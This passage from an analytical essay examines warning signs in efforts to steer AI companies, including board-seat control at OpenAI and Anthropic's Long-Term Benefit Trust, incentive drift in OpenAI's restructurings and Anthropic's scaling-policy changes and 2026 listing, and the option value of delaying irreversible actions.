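Irreversibility is the most useful of the five warning signs here, because nobody can take back stolen data or malicious software that strangers have already run. It would have been a clear objection to AISI's plan, which deliberately gave the agents internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic thought their tests were sealed off, so to notice this sign they would have had to ask what could happen if they were wrong.

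## Relying on control of an organisation later

Some people help build an AI company because they expect to be able to restrain it later. A charity might give money in return for a board seat, or founders might let safety-minded outsiders choose the directors. The company gets the money and a good reputation immediately, but safety benefits only if the people who hoped to control the company can stop it from doing something dangerous, perhaps years later.

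They have to do five things.

1. *Gain a position*, such as a board seat or the right to appoint directors.
2. *Keep it.* Terms end, conflicts of interest arise, and colleagues fall out.
3. *Receive the information.* A director can't object to a dangerous test that nobody has mentioned to her.
4. *Hold enough votes.* One director in seven can argue but can't decide.
5. *Enforce the decision.* Staff may refuse to go along with it, and investors may withdraw their money or sue.

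If each of the five steps has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The company keeps the help even if a step fails, so for the plan to reduce risk overall, the benefit of controlling the company has to be more than three times the harm that the help does.

The steps aren't independent, though. If we know only that each one succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always fail together, and 0 if each attempt fails at exactly one step.

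The conditions a director needs to keep control of a company tend to fail together, because one serious disagreement can cause several of them to fail. Executives who want to launch a product over her objections have a reason to tell her less, look for allies on the board and replace her if they can.

| | The two sides agree | The two sides are in conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 70% | 30% | 100% |
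| Chance that each step succeeds | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| Chance that all five succeed | 77% | 1.8% | 55% |

The overall chance of 55% is higher than 33%, but almost all of it comes from the situation where the two sides agree and nobody needs to be overruled. In a conflict, which is what the position was for, control works less than 2% of the time. The exact numbers are invented, but a seat that seems secure while everyone gets along is still weak evidence of control.

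A director who only wants to persuade has an easier task because she can skip the last two steps. If the first three are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, all three will succeed about half the time.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this arrangement. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money itself to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

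Karnofsky planned to rely mostly on persuasion. He meant to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He didn't need to outvote anyone to do this, so the grant fits the warning sign less well than its critics sometimes suggest.

Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It thought that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That was an excellent forecast for 2017. But the more important OpenAI became, the more harm anyone could do by strengthening it. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't discuss whether the money might bring powerful AI closer.

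Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made it easier for Karnofsky to get the board seat and to hear what was going on. They also made the seat harder to keep after the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, a competitor, and he gave it up in 2021.

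The grant was large compared with OpenAI's spending, even though it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged but not necessarily paid. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of that.

However, OpenAI could probably have found the money elsewhere. According to an account in *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, rather than selling a seat to close a deal, and wouldn't have minded much if it had refused. If that is right, the grant did little to speed up OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy also couldn't have achieved much by threatening to withdraw it.

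In a reply in the same discussion, one writer describes Karnofsky's work on the board as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. The writer adds that the difference any one director makes is hard to establish. This is fair, but the main benefit of a $30 million grant is still not supported by an example.

Open Philanthropy had planned to look for such examples. It intended to hold an informal review each year and a fuller one at the end, asking whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. These were good questions to set in advance, and detailed answers would be the best available evidence about the grant. But the list has a serious gap, because Open Philanthropy could answer every question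 favourably without considering what OpenAI would have done with less money and a weaker reputation among people worried about AI.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the reason for making the grant was to take part in early decisions.

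Nobody can check what that other company would have done. Karnofsky was also speaking before November 2023, when OpenAI's board lost a fight with its chief executive.

### Hoffman's objections to the grant

Ben Hoffman's 2017 warning about a race with DeepMind was partly a response to the grant, and he also objected to the grant itself. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* he pointed out that it was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined. Since Open Philanthropy didn't think OpenAI was short of money, Hoffman thought the money mattered less than Karnofsky's attention, a fair amount of which would now go to OpenAI.

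Hoffman soon added a second objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, replying to people who had called the seat cheap at 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. He argued that the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, it must be getting something else. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project.

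The inference is a little hasty, because OpenAI's leaders may simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice. But endorsing an organisation has a real downside, and the endorsement is hard to withdraw. In 2017, a young researcher worried about AI could reasonably have concluded from the grant that OpenAI was a good place to work, and she would still be working there after the three years were over.

Both objections count as specific, public warnings about the grant. Hoffman published them after the announcement, too late to stop the grant but early enough to influence how Karnofsky used the seat.

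They were not really warnings about losing control, though. Hoffman came closest in a comment on 3 April 2017. Someone had argued that OpenAI was by then open in name only, largely because safety-minded people worked there and Karnofsky had joined the board. Hoffman replied that "winks by insiders are of limited value" compared with institutional incentives and public coordination. This objection applies well to placing one sympathetic person on a board, but it is a single sentence with no indication of which step would fail.

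The commenter also gave Karnofsky too much credit, because Sutskever and Musk had agreed on becoming less open fourteen months before the grant.

### Musk and the board that dismissed Altman

Musk had a much stronger position than Karnofsky, but he still couldn't gain control of OpenAI. He was its co-chair and put in $38 million in its first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

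In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed far more money than donors would give, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He replied that he would stop funding the organisation until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that February.

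By then Musk's cofounders feared him much as he had feared Hassabis. His demand for control made them less willing to let him keep the influence he already had, which is roughly what Richard Ngo would expect. Musk's other source of power was his money, but withholding it gave him power only until OpenAI found another funder. Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had created a for-profit arm.

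Musk's only remaining option was to go to court. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of having "stolen a charity". He wanted the court to remove them and to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims.

The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to The Free Press Journal, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early operations to know much sooner. Musk said he would appeal.

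Even without a ruling on the mission, the case shows how the third step affects the fifth. A donor who leaves the board stops receiving board papers, but a court may still expect him to notice what the organisation is doing and to sue within two or three years. Donors who plan to rely on the courts would do better to secure a continuing right to information before they give.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, as they were legally entitled to do. Neither Karnofsky nor Musk had ever had enough votes to do that. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors were leaving the board. One of the three was Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and had joined the board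 in the year Karnofsky left it. The directors had completed the first four steps, although they complained that Altman hadn't always been candid with them, but they failed at the fifth.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its own safeguard before that happened. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against investors' profits. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number they could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money.

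Soon after Altman's return, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* asked whether Anthropic could go through something similar. A spokesperson said that the Trust, which then elected one of five directors, could never dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a repeat was still possible. The spokesperson's answer didn't rule it out, because a board can dismiss a chief executive and the Trust would one day choose most of the board.

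By October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to choose four of the company's seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted that the fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So on most questions, the Trust's directors could have lost a vote that they would have won with a full board. As far as outsiders could tell, the Trust still had the power to fill the fourth seat but had not used it.

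Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, followed on 26 October. Shares began trading on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The new structure divides power between the Trust and the founders:

- The Trust holds the single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. It has no expiry date.
- The seven founders together hold a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing more stock can't dilute it.
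- Public investors share the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

The founders decide by majority how to cast their vote, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't agree, their vote follows the way public investors vote. The arrangement begins to end once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A 450-day transition follows, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and then public investors elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

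This protects the Trust well against one danger. Before the listing, people worried that a large investor might buy enough shares to help vote the Trust out of existence and then run the company for profit. As long as the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, investors can't outvote them on ordinary matters.

The founders are harder to guard against. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold a separate class of share that lets them vote only on a few special matters, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If his reading is correct, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. Employees might use it to stop incompetent trustees from wrecking the company. But they would be most tempted to use it in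 a dispute over something profitable, which is when the Trust is supposed to matter.

Before the listing, outsiders couldn't properly judge whether the Trust could keep its position, because the trust agreement and a voting agreement were private. Under the certificate of incorporation, nobody could convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement. The voting agreement might have restricted the Trust's choice of directors. These agreements would be better evidence on that question than the number of directors the Trust elects.

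The Trust has some access to information. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both sit in seats that the Trust fills.

But trustees also have to understand what they learn. Christiano was a trustee in 2023, but none of the four serving in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. They were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Such a body may be good at noticing dishonesty or a conflict of interest. It seems less likely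 to help with a technical dispute over whether a model is safe to release, because the trustees would mostly have to choose which of Anthropic's own experts to believe.

Even with all its seats filled, the Trust has a majority of only four to three on the board. Its directors don't take orders from it, and the law requires them to consider investors' interests too. Suppose the other three directors support the company's leaders in a dispute, and each of the Trust's four independently has a 90% chance of opposing them. All four must oppose the leaders to outvote the other three, and the chance of that is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The Trust could replace a director it was unhappy with, but that takes time, and a product launch may be only days away.

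There is no public case of the Trust's directors overruling Anthropic's leaders on something the leaders cared about. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic calls the structure new, with no direct precedent among public companies. The directors could lawfully dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's could, but his colleagues might then leave too, and competitors would readily hire them. A better test of the directors' control would be a smaller dispute in which they delayed a profitable release against the founders' wishes and the staff stayed and carried out the decision.

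## Incentives that change after an organisation is founded

An AI company can move away from its founding aim even while its founders remain in charge and sincerely believe their goals haven't changed. One way this happens is *incentive drift*, the gradual change in an organisation's conduct as money, competition or funders reward something other than its founding aim.

In AI, an organisation's incentives usually start to change because of the price of computing. Training a frontier model costs more than donors will give, so a company turns to investors, who expect a return. It signs contracts for chips and data centres years in advance, and has to pay for them whether or not it has a product to sell. Customers leave if a competitor offers something better, so the least patient competitor largely sets the pace. Staff also own shares, so an employee who argues for a delay may be arguing against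 her own financial interests.

Promises also get more expensive to keep as a company grows. Suppose a start-up earning $10 million a year promises to stop selling its model for six months if it finds a serious danger. Keeping that promise would cost about $5 million in revenue. Once the company earns $10 billion a year, keeping it would cost about $5 billion, and the company would still have to pay for chips. Leaders are more likely to weaken such a promise gradually than to cancel it outright. They may narrow a definition one year and add an exception the next, and each version can look reasonable beside the one before.

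### Drift or a change of mind

A company may break a promise because its incentives have changed, or because it has learned that keeping the promise would increase risk. Outsiders can look for evidence of which explanation is right. If the reason the leaders give was already obvious when they made the promise, it probably doesn't explain why they are changing it now. Changing a rule just before following it would have hurt the company is also suspicious. And if the leaders have sincerely adopted a new view, acting on it should sometimes lose them money.

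The direction of the changes matters as well. Suppose an honest company loosens its rules in 60% of revisions, because its first promises were too strict, and a drifting company loosens them in 95%. The drifting company is about 10 times as likely to loosen its rules five times in a row ((0.95/0.6)^5). Someone who began with even odds should be about 91% confident of drift after seeing five loosenings. But if all five follow from a single new belief, such as that pausing alone is useless, they count as one piece of evidence, and confidence should rise only to about 61%.

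### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". About three weeks earlier, Musk had objected by email to a plan to pay staff partly in Y Combinator stock, because it "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. The email is reliably dated, so it shows that he had privately identified staff's financial interests as a problem before OpenAI existed, although his remedy would have increased those interests.

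In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit's control, saying it would need to spend billions on computing and staff. Investors and employees could now make money up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company.

A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that early investors in Google had made only about 20 times their money, and asked how a company that expected higher returns could also avoid concentrating power. Karen Hao gave a better warning in February 2020, after spending time at OpenAI. She reported that competition and the pressure to raise ever more money were weakening its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Her warning was specific and public, and it came nearly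 three years before ChatGPT. It was too late to affect the 2019 restructuring, but early enough to inform anyone deciding afterwards whether to join or fund OpenAI.

The limits on profit didn't last. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise them by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. Investors were pressing for a change, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, soon reserved the right to reduce its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

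In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%.

A simplified example shows the effect of removing the limits. Suppose the old structure had allowed investors and staff to receive at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under both structures if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. (This leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares if the share price rises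 more than tenfold over 15 years.) The limits would therefore have mattered most in the case they were meant for, in which OpenAI built AGI and made an enormous profit.

The 2019 change looks mostly like an honest correction. The founders had underestimated the cost of the work, said so, and were right that it would take billions of dollars. The 2025 change looks more like drift, because investors wanted the limits removed and had set a deadline. But state officials blocked part of the change, so financial pressure didn't fully determine the outcome.

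Staff shares can also make it harder to see an organisation drifting from its founding aims. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its documents let it take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped these terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them. The people best placed to warn of drift as it happened had a financial reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public objections from OpenAI's staff before May 2024 is weak evidence that it wasn't drifting.

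### Anthropic and the frontier

Seven OpenAI researchers and engineers founded Anthropic in 2021 after becoming disillusioned with OpenAI's approach to safety, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Lawfare quotes the company as justifying itself as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. Altman made a very similar argument to Musk about Google in 2015.

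In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company had finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for safety testing, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic's decision to wait probably cost it billions of dollars.

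A month after publishing its aim, though, Anthropic was telling investors something different. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted in its pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

Some people thought this broke a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, recalled that Amodei had told him the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Gwern had a similar recollection of a conversation in October 2022. Nobody has produced a written promise, and the published aim was weaker, so Anthropic may have kept to that aim while disappointing people who relied on what they had heard.

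### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains the two levels that mattered first. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place.

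The exceptions grew in stages. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under level 3, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to stop, leaving out some of its own employees. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

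One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones could set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The blogger eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, notes that the company also said some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry.

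Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so the first reason already applied when it made the promise. But Amodei had hoped that the policy would press competitors to make similar promises and eventually inspire binding laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but few binding laws followed, so Anthropic had some new evidence that its original plan wasn't working. The timing counts against Anthropic, because that same month it reported that its newest model did so well on most of its automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next level.

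itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, observes that every weakening came at a higher valuation, and that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, so nearly anything the company did, good or bad, would have come at a higher valuation.

Simeon Campos, who runs SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, had publicly criticised these policies in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its own. He argued that their thresholds were too vague and that their name made voluntary promises sound like proper risk management. He also explained how a company could loosen its rules without openly breaking them, but he didn't foresee Anthropic giving up the pause because of competition. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade when the 2024 version replaced some measurable limits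 with vaguer ones, but Campos already thought the policies were too vague, so the lower grade isn't independent confirmation.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus gives unusually good evidence of the commercial pressure on the company. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months, customers would mostly keep using the old ones until a competitor offered something better, so the lost revenue would depend on what competitors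 did and wouldn't necessarily be 80%.

Anthropic's partners add to the pressure. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through Amazon and Google, which also invest in it, supply its computing and compete with it (Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026)). By November 2026 it had about $895 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)). Some are conditional or can be cancelled, but The Indian Express lists about $269 billion of minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic largely has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

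However, Anthropic could easily afford a short delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, as thezvi points out. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so losing all revenue for six weeks would have cost about $7.8 billion, or 6% of those reserves. Postponing one training run costs much less. A long pause is hard because of contracts that assume years of rapid growth.

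The prospectus also describes a plan that could make drift more dangerous. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic warned investors that the plan might advance capabilities faster than it can develop matching safety measures (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026)). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning isn't a forecast. But during a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

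### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was postponing its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called the delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

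Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It began testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making its successors more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

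This is evidence against a simple story of drift. In June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival verifiably did the same, but in November it acted alone. The delay also weakens its main reason for dropping the pledge in February, because it showed that a company could delay alone without its business failing. Anthropic could fairly answer that it chose a delay of about six weeks, whereas the old pledge could have stopped it for an unknown time.

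Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. It objects that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. It adds that no outsider can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. But the October disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the delay probably happened, and Anthropic had decided on it before it could benefit from the November publicity.

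The share price rose 15.9% that day, but we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock at the day's close. Investors also noticed a passage in the essay about replacing outside software with programs that Claude had helped write, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell.

After about eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that applied to all of its work, a project that took twelve weeks in 2025 would take six, and a six-week delay would bring one such project back to twelve. That delay would be useful, but every later project would still take half as long as before.

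Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The 2023 pledge at least had tests and thresholds, so people could tell when Anthropic had weakened it.

| Date | Commitment | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | OpenAI will work free of any need for financial return | It created a for-profit arm in 2019 |
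| Apr 2018 | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | It has never announced that this condition applies, so the promise is untested |
| Mar 2019 | Profits above a limit will go to OpenAI's nonprofit | It removed the limits in 2025 and gave the nonprofit shares |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic doesn't wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress | It held back the first Claude, but by 2024 had one of the most capable public models |
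| Jul 2023 | OpenAI will give 20% of the computing power it has secured to controlling superintelligence | It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune*'s sources said the team never got that much |
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | It delayed Claude 3.7 for nearly a week of tests in 2025, and dropped the pledge in 2026 |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic will delay pretraining until at least January | Too early to judge |

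The promises that the companies broke were mostly expensive and open-ended, while the companies more readily accepted delays that were short or had a flexible end date. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.7, its safety team feared that the model could help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests despite competition and an unfinished funding round. The team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, so we don't know what Amodei would have done if the tests had confirmed its fears.

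### Nonprofits that depend on AI companies

Research groups can depend on frontier companies without selling anything to the public. In November 2024 the nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems for testing AI, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had access to most of the questions and answers, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known it was involved.

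Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But a verbal agreement with a customer is a weak basis for an independent test. Because the contract kept the deal secret, it isn't surprising that nobody seems to have warned about it publicly beforehand.

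Epoch later showed some independence. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. It suggested innocent explanations for the gap, such as a different version of the model and less computing power per problem, but it still published a result that must have been unwelcome to its funder.

The same month, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train their models. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch largely to give people worried about AI risk better forecasts of AI. Habryka said the new company seemed to confirm that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities.

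Money is a poor explanation for why at least one of the founders left Epoch to start Mechanize. Barnett had argued publicly against an indefinite pause on AI in September 2023, nineteen months before he had a company that would profit from faster progress. He seems to have sincerely disagreed with Epoch's funders, who could have found this out by reading what he wrote. Funders who only check whether people's aims have changed will miss those who never shared the funders' aim. Barnett's sincerity doesn't make the effect on risk any better, since Mechanize can use what its founders learned at Epoch whatever their reasons for leaving.

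Money from Anthropic's founders and employees may soon create a larger dependence. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have pledged shares to charity. Some of that will probably go to AI safety groups, whose budgets would then rise and fall with Anthropic's share price even if the company never contacted them. A group that expects such a gift has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic now, before it has received anything it would have to disclose.

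## Actions that cannot be undone and actors who decide alone

Irreversibility is a warning sign because an irreversible mistake keeps doing damage after everyone has recognised it. Nobody can make readers forget a published technique for building stronger AI, whereas a nonprofit that has stopped criticising an AI company can start again the next year. The danger is greater when several people could each take the action without the others' agreement, because the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to go ahead.

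### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about whether to develop wilderness. Building on a wild valley is hard to undo, but waiting a year leaves the option to build later, when people may know more about what the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this chance to learn is a reason to preserve the land for now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks.

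*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The OECD calls Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value". It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and waiting brings new information.

Suppose a safety group is deciding whether to publish a technique. There is a 60% chance that publication does 100 units of good and a 40% chance that it does 120 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is

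0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−120) = 60 − 48 = +12.

Now suppose that a year of study would reveal the truth, and that the delay would cost 10% of the gain. The group would publish only if the technique turned out to be helpful, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = +54.

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth four and a half times as much. If the delay reduced the gain by 85%, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 15 = +9, and the group should publish now. The two choices are equally good when the delay reduces the gain by 80%. A safety technique for a model that companies will replace in six months could easily lose that much value in a year.

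The group also has to learn something by waiting. In the table, a delay always costs 10% of the gain.

| What the group does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | +12 |
| Waits and learns the truth | +54 |
| Waits for a verdict that is right 75% of the time | +28.5 |
| Waits for a verdict that is right 60% of the time | +13.2 |
| Waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway | +6 |

The option value in this example is 48, the difference between the value of waiting with perfect information and the value of waiting with none. *Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes this from the value of information in the whole decision. The latter is 42 here, because a group that expected to learn nothing would publish at once and get 12.

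Waiting is barely better than acting now if the resulting judgment would be barely better than a guess, so people who recommend waiting should say what they expect to find out. Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of RLHF after ChatGPT had come out, so a year of study beforehand would probably not have shown whether to publish it.

So far the example has assumed that nobody can stop the harm. Suppose instead that the 120 units of harm build up at 12 a year for ten years, and that the group can stop it after the first year. Publishing now is then worth 60 − 0.4 × 12 = +55.2, slightly more than waiting for certainty, and the chance of success needed to break even falls from 55% to 11%. If the group couldn't stop the harm, noticing the sign reversal early would not prevent any of the ten years' damage.

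But the group has to notice its mistake. If that took five years, publishing now would be worth only +36, and waiting would again be better. Poor feedback makes such delays likely in AI policy.

### How hard common actions are to undo

The table ranks five typical actions from easiest to hardest to undo, based on a judgement about their lasting effects. It does not measure how likely each action is to do harm.

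| Action | What people can still undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private memo | The author can correct it with the same few readers | What they remember, and any copy that leaks |
| Grant | The funder can refuse to renew it and may be able to stop later payments | Money already spent, staff hired and the funder's endorsement |
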